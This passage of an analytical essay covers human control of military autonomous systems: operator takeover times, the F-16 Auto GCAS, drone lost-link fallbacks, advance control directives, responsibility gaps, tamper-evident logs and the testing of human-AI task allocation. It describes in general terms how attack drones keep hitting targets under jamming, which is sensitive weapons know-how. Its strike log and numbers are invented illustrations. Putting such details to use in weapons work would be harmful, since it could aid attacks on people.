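Some handovers leave far less time. Suppose a drone's autopilot fails 30 seconds before the drone would leave its area. The monitor detects the failure in 5 seconds, and operators in trials took over in 20 seconds on average, for a total of 25 seconds. But if one operator in twenty took more than 40 seconds, the total for that operator is over 45, and the drone leaves its area. Planners should therefore use the slow times from their trials rather than the average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses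 Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* notes that most takeover research still reports averages.

Two cars broke the rule by a wide margin in road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*. In situations that their steering software couldn't handle, one car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane and the other 0.47 seconds. The paper's minimum for a safe takeover is 2.72 seconds, but that figure is an average, and many drivers need longer.

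If a warning leaves too little time for someone to take over, engineers have to find an earlier sign or shorten the takeover, for instance by having the second operator follow the mission from the start. Making the alarm louder won't help. If engineers can't do either, the machine must do something acceptable without an operator.

### When the aircraft takes over from the pilot

Auto GCAS, the software that pulled the unconscious student's F-16 out of its dive, can act when the pilot can't respond at all. It acted about four seconds after the instructor's first call to recover, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, those systems gave false alarms and were useless to a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented, and a pilot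 who did respond might make the wrong manoeuvre.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the system determines when to recover the aircraft. The computer uses a digital terrain map to scan the ground ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of what the aircraft could hit. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb. Both the profile and the predicted path include a margin for uncertainty. The computer starts the recovery at the last moment when the aircraft would still clear the ground. A dive alone can't be the trigger, because fighters point at the ground all the time.

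Waiting until the last moment also keeps the system from annoying pilots. To find out how late it had to act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues call the result a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance and the point where a maximum-effort recovery would only just clear the ground. Earlier designs used height, which is a poor guide because an aircraft at 1,000 feet is in no danger if it is flying level over a plain, but has one second left if it is falling at 1,000 feet a second.

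Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' aims in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system must not endanger the aircraft or pilot, and it must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation. So, by design, it will not prevent some crashes, because doing so could cause others or disrupt a mission.

The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Accounts differ on whether the pilot can intervene sooner. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* reports that the system locks the controls during the recovery, while Lockheed Martin mentions an override and describes the student waking up and adding to the pull. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) treats the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm.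 A safety paper from NLR reports that the test team on an earlier F-16 first let pilots override the system at any time, but that extensive testing and talks with F-22 pilots led the team to change its mind. A disoriented pilot may use an override to pull the wrong way, but without one the pilot can't correct the computer's mistakes.

The system has saved about a dozen aircraft, which is a very good record. The often-quoted figure of 98% is a different kind of evidence, since it is the share of past crashes that the system was designed to prevent. Other air forces want the system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation, and the two have been testing new flight software released in July, as 自由時報 (Liberty Times, 2026) reported. On 2 December, מעריב (Maariv, 2026) reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens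 of millions of dollars for a system of this kind in its own F-16s. Pilots may trust the system too much. Two arrows on the pilot's display converge as a pull-up approaches, and Lyons and colleagues point out that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

The success of Auto GCAS is weak evidence that a machine could take over an attack when the operator is overwhelmed, because an attack lacks almost everything that makes the system work, including a danger that instruments can measure. Practically no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the software never has to guess what the pilot intends, but a commander may want a launcher hit at ten o'clock and spared at noon. A needless pull-up spoils a manoeuvre, but the pilot gets the aircraft back, whereas a strike can't be undone. Engineers could also test Auto GCAS by flying at mountains with a margin, and had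 made over 2,500 automatic recoveries by 2009, but there is no similarly harmless way to test whether a machine should have killed someone.

The ranking of aims may be the most transferable part. In the illustrative battery, "do no harm" would rank above "destroy launchers", and an automatic takeover would nearly always stop the guns.

### When the link is gone

A drone that loses its link to its operator can hold, return, abort or continue. Someone has to choose this fallback behaviour before the mission, because the operator cannot send commands once the link is lost.

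| Fallback | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The link may soon come back, and there is fuel | The drone circles inside the jamming, where the enemy can find it |
| Return | The link seems to be gone for good | Jamming may also have cut off satellite navigation; the route may lead the enemy to the operator |
| Abort | A weapon is on its way and its target may have changed | The target escapes, and the weapon has to come down somewhere |
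| Continue | A person has just chosen the target | Nobody can stop the attack if the scene changes |

The first two work well together for a surveillance drone. For example, a drone that has fuel for 20 minutes, needs 8 to get home and keeps 2 in reserve can hold for 10 minutes and then return. If the link recovers during those 10 minutes, the operator needs a briefing, like anyone else taking over. The drone should first send a short record of what changed while it was alone, and should not simply carry on with what it was doing before.

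The problem is harder with weapons, and armies in Ukraine have had to face it on a large scale. Many of the small attack drones there depend on a video link, which jamming often breaks as the drone gets close to its target. Without a fallback, the drone crashes or misses. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with onboard terminal guidance. The operator picks a target on the screen and locks on to it. Software then tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost.

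This is "continue", but for a short time and with a target that a person chose. For illustration, a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and in that time a person running at 3 metres a second can cover 60 metres, easily enough to reach the vehicle. The operator can't call the drone off, just as a gunner can't call back a shell. On this description, terminal guidance is prior control exercised a few seconds ahead, much like the torpedo whose crew decides at launch.

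Two things could change that. First, smoke or a passing lorry can make the software lose the target and lock on to something similar, so the drone attacks a vehicle nobody chose. Designers could have the drone abort when the match becomes poor, though it would then miss more often. Second, designers could let a drone that has lost its target look for a new one. The hardware might be nearly identical, but the software would be choosing the target. A high hit rate wouldn't show which of these had happened, because it can include hits on vehicles the operator never locked on to.

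Both armies also counter jamming without relying on autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The cable limits the range and can snag or break, but if it holds, the operator keeps real-time control until the end of the flight.

### How much to decide in advance

Every fallback is a decision someone made earlier. Three recent proposals would go further and rely on such decisions for much of the mission.

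*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which people set down how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. It would set down how a machine should act when it is out of contact, or when it works too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. It would describe the machine, the conditions it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down a cyber defence or speed up a months-long undersea patrol until people can follow each decision. Once deployed, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the matching instructions and keep a record for the commander.

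A directive for one of the illustrative drones might let it keep filming for ten minutes after losing the link, send it home at once if it detects a crowd, and expire at 11:45 because the market opens at noon. Devitt's strongest reason for using such directives is that careful moral reasoning can't be hurried. She argues that an autonomous weapon ought to have one if the weapon is justified, but she doesn't argue that any particular weapon is.

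The medical comparison has two weaknesses. Patients make directives about their own bodies, while a commander's directive may determine what happens to strangers who never agreed to it. A doctor who finds that a directive doesn't fit the case can also stop and work out what the patient would have wanted, but the drone can only compare the situation with the directive.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it after launch. He thinks this depends on whether people control the "policy loop", the rules the weapon follows, rather than the "firing loop", in which it carries them out. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites, or sends it at night when farmers are indoors, and adds sensors and no-strike lists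 to narrow what it might hit. Wood considers a weapon used this way an extension of the user's will. Mistakes are still possible, as with a grenade thrown into a building, but he thinks they show only that people control their actions and never fully control the outcomes.

He adds that decision-support systems keep a person in the loop but can still lead that person to defer to the machine, because its recommendation comes first and shapes everything after it. On this view, an officer who plans an attack carefully and then releases the weapon may have more control than one who approves a list at 20 seconds a name. This is hard to deny if the reports from Gaza are accurate.

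But Wood's idea of control is broad. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is just using it negligently. That fits badly with his own requirement that users be able to foresee reasonably well what a weapon will do, and it falls short of the NATO description, which requires an informed choice. Much of the disagreement about weapons that nobody can recall is about what control means. If it means authorship of the rules, advance decisions can supply all of it, but if it means being able to influence who gets hit, they supply only as much as the planner could foresee.

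In the third proposal, *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), Annett and Giordano argued that human approval at the moment of a strike comes far too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses only from the remaining options. In the illustrative mission, the software might have decided which stretch of road to search and which flag to show first before the operator decided anything. Approving every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive, so they want to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights. The weights would preserve slow-changing elements, such as the commander's aims and policy limits, and would strengthen or weaken the software's quick reactions according to the situation.

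Their diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is still a sketch. It hasn't been tested, and it isn't obvious how to turn an instruction like "spare the market" into a weight. The diagnosis also isn't a reason to drop final approval. If earlier choices narrow the last one, a commander can set limits on those choices and still give the final approval.

### How advance decisions age

The main objection to all three is that the situation changes after the decision. Suppose that about once every four hours something happens on the illustrative road that would change the commander's mind, and that these events come at random. The chance that an advance decision still holds is then:

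| Time since the decision | Chance that nothing relevant has changed |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 78% |
| 6 hours | 22% |

A locked-on drone in its last seconds and a weapon that circles all afternoon both rely on control people exercised earlier, but the situation has much more time to change while the weapon circles. How often it changes depends on the place. In open sea, a relevant change might happen once a month, so six hours of circling would matter little.

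Devitt and Wood, who defend advance decisions, both allow for changing circumstances. Devitt's machine would detect differences from the conditions in its directive. Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the distance and time between launch and impact increase, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. These safeguards are useful, but they work best against changes that somebody expected. A drone can check for a crowd if its directive mentions crowds, but it would still miss a funeral that nobody planned for. Such events are the main reason for wanting a person there.

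Patients can also change a directive for as long as they are able to decide. The commander loses that option when the link fails, which is when the directive takes effect. An advance permission to attack should therefore expire automatically after a period that depends on how quickly the area changes, and a weapon whose permission has expired should stop looking for targets. Defence against incoming missiles is the hardest case, because people on the ship may die if the system stops. Even so, the captain can renew the permission every hour while the ship is in open water and let it lapse before entering a harbour.

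## Keeping responsibility clear while tasks move

In a mission with several handovers, many people may contribute to a single strike. In the illustrative mission, they would include the commander who set the area and the limits, the engineers who built the software, both operators, and whoever decided when the software should offer a task to someone else. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who should answer for it. Armies had this problem long before AI, but moving tasks makes it worse. The holder of a task can change within seconds, so a witness who gets the time wrong by half a minute may name the wrong person. Software may also have chosen the new holder, and nobody can cross-examine or punish software.

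### Why the blame lands on the operator

The person nearest the machine often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for such people. She points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 is her most useful for understanding handovers. In 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot passed control to two junior pilots. One of them made the terrible mistake of pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, and neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, but American headlines were mostly about the pilots. Elish traces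 this partly to the certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, a problem with the handover itself can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

Software that allocates tasks could have the same protection. If its specification only requires it to offer a task to a qualified person, it meets that specification even when the person is too busy to read the offer.

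An operator who becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failures, may still be partly at fault. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. The car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

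Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents, but the technicians mostly escaped blame. They couldn't have seen the fault, and by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. She concludes that crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised accident, which is a good reason to secure the records before any press conference.

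Making a person responsible for catching an AI's errors can shift the blame onto that person. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends medicines that shouldn't go together, and the nurse whose job is to check it takes the blame for missing the mistake. Experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggest that when a person and an AI share responsibility for an error, people tend to assign more of it to the person, even when they are that person.

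### Is there a responsibility gap?

Other writers fear the opposite, that nobody will be responsible at all. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine does something that no one is responsible for, but a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. In his example, a drone with orders to engage legitimate targets bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander didn't choose the target, and the drone isn't a moral agent. Those who believe in the gap add that engineers can't foresee what software will do if it keeps learning in use.

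Himmelreich replies that the commander does control something. By his definition, people control an outcome if they can give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs when they give it and doesn't occur when they don't. If sending out the drones and battery in the example creates a 1-in-200 chance of destroying a civilian vehicle, and keeping them at base creates none, the commander controls whether anyone on the road faces that risk, but can't determine which lorry the battery might hit.

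This seems right, though Himmelreich deliberately sets aside what the commander has to know. A commander who was told the risk was 1 in 200 when it was really 1 in 20 controlled the risk but misjudged it. The testers who supplied the figure have to answer for it, and the designers may have to as well. Designers may not deserve blame for a failure nobody could have foreseen, but they can still owe people an explanation and a repair. Wood (2024), replying to a paper on collective responsibility, thinks some identifiable person is responsible in almost all cases for deploying the weapon and for what follows. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap.

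A strict responsibility gap is unlikely in the illustrative mission, because a person confirms every strike and the allocation software follows limits that a person entered. The greater danger is that the many people involved can each blame someone else. If the software learned for itself when to move tasks, the argument about a responsibility gap would apply again, which is another reason to use fixed rules.

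*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) draws on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci to distinguish between kinds of responsibility gap. There can be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or nobody who was in a position to prevent the harm. A good record helps with blame and explanation, but if nobody could have prevented the harm, it only shows that it was too late to intervene.

### What the law requires

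Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to control their forces. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to
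- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has a slightly different test of knowledge, which is whether superiors knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty, but customary law contains a similar rule.

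Command responsibility applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime. A machine can't commit one, and an operator's honest mistake usually isn't one, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. So a commander who gave an operator an impossible workload might escape command responsibility if the operator then struck civilians by mistake. A court could still examine the commander's own orders, and national military law may punish negligence.

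A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even if they exceed their orders. The articles don't generally require intent or knowledge, but the obligation itself may. For example, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target depends on what the attackers could have found out at the time. A responsible state must stop the breach and make full reparation, though few victims have a court where they can claim it.

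Responsibility under both branches of the law therefore depends on what people knew and could have done at a particular moment, and people are unlikely to remember that accurately after a busy hour on the road.

### One holder and one signature

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must keep three roles in the use of weapons. Roughly, someone has to be able to stop a failure from becoming an attack (the "fail-safe actor"), someone has to answer for the result (the "accountability attractor"), and someone has to make the moral decision (the "moral agency enactor"). An operator who keeps only the accountability role is a crumple zone, taking the blame for a result they could neither prevent nor decide. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful human control* that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

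This suggests that when tasks move, each one should have one named human holder at all times. If an autopilot is steering, the record should list the autopilot as doing the job and a person as responsible for it. If two people must confirm a target near the market, those are two tasks with one holder each. If a holder drops out, the task goes to the commander by default, and the battery can't fire in that area until somebody else accepts the task.

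Someone also has to answer for the allocation policy, the rules about which tasks move, when, and to whom. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do. This would establish who must answer, but a general who signs for software they can't judge or change would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A limited form of responsibility would be better. One officer would review the trial results and could refuse to sign. The signature would cover one software version, a list of triggers for moving tasks, and a list of the people and systems allowed to hold them. Each new version would need to be signed for again.

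### What the log should hold

A useful log entry records the task's holder, the time and trigger of the transfer, the information shown, the options available and the acknowledgement. The Senate draft's records, which cover the data and logic behind target selection, would leave out much of this. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends recording both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it.

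The case for recording the options comes from an experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which 274 people watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that kept running into problems. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six.

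Participants rejected every action in under 2% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues suggest that the option to do so was a pseudo-choice because rejecting could not rescue the drone. The experiment measured how responsible volunteers felt in a simulation, not how responsible they were. Still, a log that lists "decline" as an option should also show what would have happened after declining.

The log should be tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The usual method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint. Changing an entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. The unit sends the latest fingerprint to an outside office every minute, and an investigator can later check that the log still produces it. This exposes changes to old entries, but not entries that were false when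 the system wrote them. The clocks used to timestamp entries also have to agree, or the log may show an operator accepting a task before anyone offered it.

### Reading the log of a bad strike

In this invented extract from the illustrative surge, A is the first operator and B the second.

| Time | Task and holder | Trigger | Information shown | Options open | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
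| 10:42:00 | Whole road: A | Second surge alarm in a row | Forecast of 80 flags an hour from 10:50 | Call B; slow the search; carry on | A calls B after 6 seconds |
| 10:47:00 | West: A. East: B | B answers the readiness question correctly | Waiting flags, crane lorries, market at noon | Accept; ask for more time | B accepts aloud and A repeats it |
| 11:10:00 | East: commander, no firing | Monitor finds B's link down | "East has no operator" | Slow the search; find someone; leave east closed | None |
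| 11:10:05 | East: offered to A | Software finds A qualified | "Take east?" | Accept; decline, and the offer returns in 10 seconds | A accepts after 2 seconds |
| 11:12:30 | Whole road: A | Flag on a lorry in the east | Live image, but not B's rejection of this lorry at 11:04 | Confirm; reject; postpone | A confirms after 21 seconds, older image unopened |

The battery fires and destroys a crane lorry.

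An investigator who reads only the names and acknowledgements could easily blame A, who accepted the east, confirmed the flag and skipped the older image. But the other columns show that at 11:10, checks already took 67% of A's time, and accepting the east raised that to 133%. The offer didn't include either figure, although the monitor had both. A got no briefing, and if A had declined, the offer would have come back ten seconds later, so accepting was close to a pseudo-choice. B had identified the lorry correctly eight minutes before the strike, but the software didn't pass that on.

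So the officer who signed the policy has to explain to the investigator why the software could offer a task to someone already over the 50% limit, and the testers have to say whether they ever tried that case. The commander had only five seconds before the software made its offer, but then had more than two minutes to take the east back.

A still bears some responsibility. Silence never counts as a yes, so A could have postponed the flag. The log is evidence of whether a competent operator at 133% load would have thought of that, but a person has to make the judgement. The policy also needed a rule that the software may offer a task only to someone whose load would stay under the limit after accepting it. If there is no such person, the task stays with the commander and the east stays closed.

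### Where each duty belongs

Few of the important decisions in this log were made in the two minutes before the strike. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum devised an oversight framework that helps to classify the others, and Boardman and McNeish consider it perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature. It has three layers: governance (laws, institutions and policy), the socio-technical layer (people working with machines) and the technical layer (the machine itself). Each layer applies before, during and after use, and this table fills in the nine resulting cells for the illustrative mission.

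| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Lawyers review the allocation policy; one officer signs it | An outside office receives the fingerprints and can ask questions the same day | An independent body reads the log; the state repairs the harm |
| Socio-technical | Operators practise handovers, including refusing one | Each task has one named holder, who acknowledges it | Investigators interview everyone from the signatory down |
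| Technical | Engineers test offers to overloaded operators | The software blocks such offers and writes the log | Engineers preserve the evidence and correct the rules |

The hardest cell to fill in the table is governance during use. The framework's creators found no independent institution that oversees a weapon while a force is using it. Boardman and McNeish fill the cell with doctrine, rules of engagement, command structures and legal advice, all of which can come from inside the chain of command. Having an outside official watch every mission live would be impractical and perhaps dangerous, so the table relies on these weaker controls. Checks after use are easier to arrange. Dutch forces, for instance, file a report after each use of a weapon, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor.

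The findings then have to reach the people who write the next policy. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues argue that governance efforts are often one-time exercises. They propose linked feedback loops for governance, design, development and operation. In the illustrative case, a corrected rule about overloaded operators should reach every unit that uses the same software.

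### How the log itself can mislead

"Accept" shows only that someone pressed a button, not that A understood what was in the east. The log should therefore keep the readiness question and the answer, as it did for B. If there is no time for a question, the system should mark the transfer as unbriefed and block firing until the new holder has caught up.

Operators may also see the log as evidence collected against them. Their names appear on nearly every line, while the person who signed the policy may not appear at all. Recording the signatory's name with every transfer would help, and so would a rule that investigators examine the policy before the operator's actions. Boardman and McNeish want an organisational culture in which people can report mistakes and loss of control. Civil aviation encourages this by separating safety investigations from proceedings about blame. Armed forces could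 do the same for near misses, but they can't promise it for a suspected war crime, and commanders should tell operators this beforehand.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, warns that talk of a human "in the loop" somewhat reassures people that humans are accountable, although the phrase sets no standard for how much a human must contribute. He cites Ashley Deeks's book on the "double black box", the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI. A classified log could make the problem worse, since an army could claim to have a complete record and show it to no one. An inspector with a security clearance, from outside the chain of command, could read the whole log. The army could also publish how often its software offered tasks to overloaded operators. It could publish the log's fingerprints too, which reveal almost nothing about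 the contents but would stop anyone from secretly rewriting the log before a court sees it.

Because the log names commanders who intervene, some might keep away in the hope of looking uninvolved. The law may encourage this. In 2001, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders are liable for ignoring information available to them, but not merely for failing to seek it out. Under that standard, a commander with no monitor might be legally safer than one with a good monitor. The "should have known" test in the Rome Statute is stricter.

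Armed forces can reduce the temptation by requiring commanders to receive the alarms and by logging each alarm that reaches them, along with their response or lack of one. The entry at 11:10:00 does this. But commanders may then intervene in everything to protect themselves, and take tasks from operators who are coping well. They also need the option of recording that they saw the alarm and decided to leave the operator alone, with their reasons.

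## Testing whether the arrangement works

The crane lorry in the illustrative log might have survived if testers had tried offering the eastern half of the road to an operator who was already busy. They could easily stage that case in a simulator, provided someone thought of it and decided beforehand what counted as a pass.

### What an evaluator should ask to see

Before a commander relies on the arrangement, an evaluator should see evidence that the monitor detects real losses of control, that moving tasks between people and AI restores control, and that an outsider can work out from the log who decided what.

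Testers need a way to tell, independently of the monitor, when an operator has lost control. If they count control as lost whenever the alarm sounds, the monitor will always appear correct. In a simulator, they can plant crane lorries among the flags and look for cases where the operator confirmed one without opening the older image. They can then report what share of these lapses the monitor caught, how long it took to catch them, and how many false alarms it raised in a six-hour watch.

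Moving a task can reduce workload without restoring control. When the second operator joins the example mission, the first operator's workload falls at once, but the second may need minutes to learn the road. Control has returned when both are completing their checks and rejecting the planted lorries. Even then, it might have returned without moving the task, because the convoy had passed. So in some trials the alarm should sound but no tasks should move, to show how often the problem ends by itself.

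The testers can check the log by giving it to two investigators who weren't present. For ten moments in the trial, each investigator writes down who held each task, what that person could see and what else they could have done. The testers then compare the answers with a full recording. If the investigators can't agree on who held the east at 11:10, a court probably couldn't determine it from the log either.

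### From the desk to the field

Talking through a scenario at a desk is the test that needs the fewest resources. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend scenarios that cover what could go wrong as well as what is expected to happen. For each one, the team works out who makes the moral decisions, when, with what information and under how much time pressure.

*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) describes a useful scenario. Dozens of small drones carrying grenades are heading for a UN compound while refugees walk towards it. The commander watches the refugees through a drone's camera so that her defences don't shoot down an attacking drone above them. Then her picture disappears. She can keep firing and risk hitting refugees, cease fire and leave the compound exposed, or switch the defences to fully automatic. In automatic mode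 they still receive the drone's data, but they are less accurate than a skilled operator. A team discussing the scenario at a desk could ask how soon she would notice a frozen picture, and whether anyone had authorised the automatic mode for use near civilians. But the team isn't under time pressure, so the exercise can't show whether she could make the choice in thirty seconds.

Simulator trials add the time pressure. Testers can plant wrong classifications, cut links and send surges of flags. They should also combine these, such as by cutting the second operator's link during a surge, because the failures in the illustrative log occurred together. Some watches should contain no planted failures, because a crew that expects trouble every ten minutes will be more alert than one in its fifth quiet hour.

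Field exercises then add real radios, bad weather, tired people and an opposing team with jammers and lorries full of pipe. The battery fires no live rounds. Exercises are expensive, so there will be few trials, but they can expose problems that the simulator's designers left out.

Elands and colleagues want the system checked periodically throughout its service life, possibly with a new evaluation at the start of each mission, because any approval covers a specific system in a specific context. For example, a unit that trained on open roads would have to test again if it moved to a town.

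### A fair comparison

Suppose testers compare dynamic allocation with one unaided operator on the busy road. The unaided operator has a load of 133%. Dynamic allocation adds a second operator and software that fetches the older images, which brings each person's load to 44%. It will perform much better, but only because two people with software can do more than one person without it.

The comparison should therefore include a well-designed fixed allocation, in which both operators and the same software work together from the start and no tasks are reassigned. This arrangement is much harder to outperform. If the two do equally well, the fixed one is probably better, since it has no handovers that could go wrong. Dynamic allocation would then be worth using only for what it saves, such as the time of a second operator, who could do other work for most of the day.

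The order of the arrangements also has to vary. Crews learn the road, the screens and the places where testers tend to hide crane lorries, so whichever arrangement comes last has an advantage, unless the crew is exhausted by then. Three arrangements can come in six orders, and testers should give each order to the same number of crews. The STAR-SKY pilot study didn't do this, so practice could explain some of its results. Even with varied orders, a crew may carry habits from one arrangement into the next. Testers can separately analyse each crew's first session, which no earlier session could have influenced, but this analysis uses only a third of the data.

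### Three measures of control

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for laboratory tests. *Experienced control* is how much people feel in control, measured with questionnaires and interviews. *Moral ability* is whether the person deciding had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decision and understand its moral complications. If that person set rules in advance, their moral ability depends on how accurately they could predict the situation. In a *values evaluation*, team members say afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

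The three evaluations can give different results, so testers should report them separately. An operator may feel in control while approving flags on an out-of-date image. In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, volunteers could give sensible reasons for their decisions even though their accuracy showed that they found the task hard. Hindsight biases the values evaluation, because people who know that a lorry driver died will judge the same 21-second check more harshly. Testers could reduce this bias by having some people judge the decision before they learn the outcome.

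TNO's study with eight soldiers was an early use of this approach. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. In the scenario, each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. A robot might search a house, help sort the injured by urgency, or lose its network connection. A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake in such a mission.

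The soldiers worried about constant approvals, so the researchers made limiting communication a requirement. Robots out of sight also made the soldiers uneasy, which led to a requirement to show each robot's location and activity. The soldiers also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was friendly. In the workshop they pointed out that a camera 70 centimetres off the ground could miss a victim whom a standing person would see. They expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and vanish quickly.

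Eight people are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects 30% of soldiers, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight will run into it. If it affects 5%, the chance is only 34%. Eight people can't show how common a problem is, and if none of them reports one, it could still affect as many as 31% of soldiers. The study was a good way to find out what to build and test next, but it didn't compare different ways of dividing the work, so it doesn't show that more prior control would have left these soldiers better off.

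### Experiments from Delft

Verhagen's (2026) Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a larger experiment. In a simulated burning building, 72 people supervised a firefighting AI that rated the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6. The AI made the less sensitive decisions itself and handed the others to the participants, such as whether to send firefighters in for a victim. Each participant worked with a cautious version that handed over decisions rated above 3.5 and a more autonomous version that handed over only those rated above 5.0. Verhagen varied the order of the versions, the tasks and the names of the two AIs.

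In an earlier survey, people became uncomfortable with an AI making a decision once the decision's sensitivity rating reached about 4.2. So when the autonomous version kept a decision rated between 4.2 and 5.0, participants arguably should have taken it back, but on average they did so only 27% of the time. The 4.2 threshold is an average from other people, as Verhagen acknowledges, and some participants may have disagreed with it. Even so, 27% is a poor result for anyone who relies on a supervisor to step in.

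The cautious version gave people 71% of the decisions and the autonomous one 19%, yet only 53% of participants noticed that the two differed. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result from a trial in which people and a robot shared a puzzle. When participants reassigned tasks by voice command, all of them knew why the tasks had moved. When the robot allocated tasks automatically, 31% could name the causes and 30% said they hadn't paid attention. One participant preferred the automatic version and trusted it without understanding it. A satisfaction questionnaire would have missed this lack of understanding, so testers should ask operators who holds each task and why it last moved.

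Verhagen also varied what the AI explained. Participants who saw the likely consequences of each option took more decisions back from the AI than those who saw how it had calculated its rating or got no extra information. But their overall control score didn't differ significantly. That score is the lowest of five measures, which include experienced control and how often people intervened correctly. Among participants who saw the consequences, wrong or missing interventions determined the score less often and low experienced control determined it more often, perhaps because making more decisions is demanding. An explanation can thus improve what people do and make them feel more hurried without either effect showing in the overall score.

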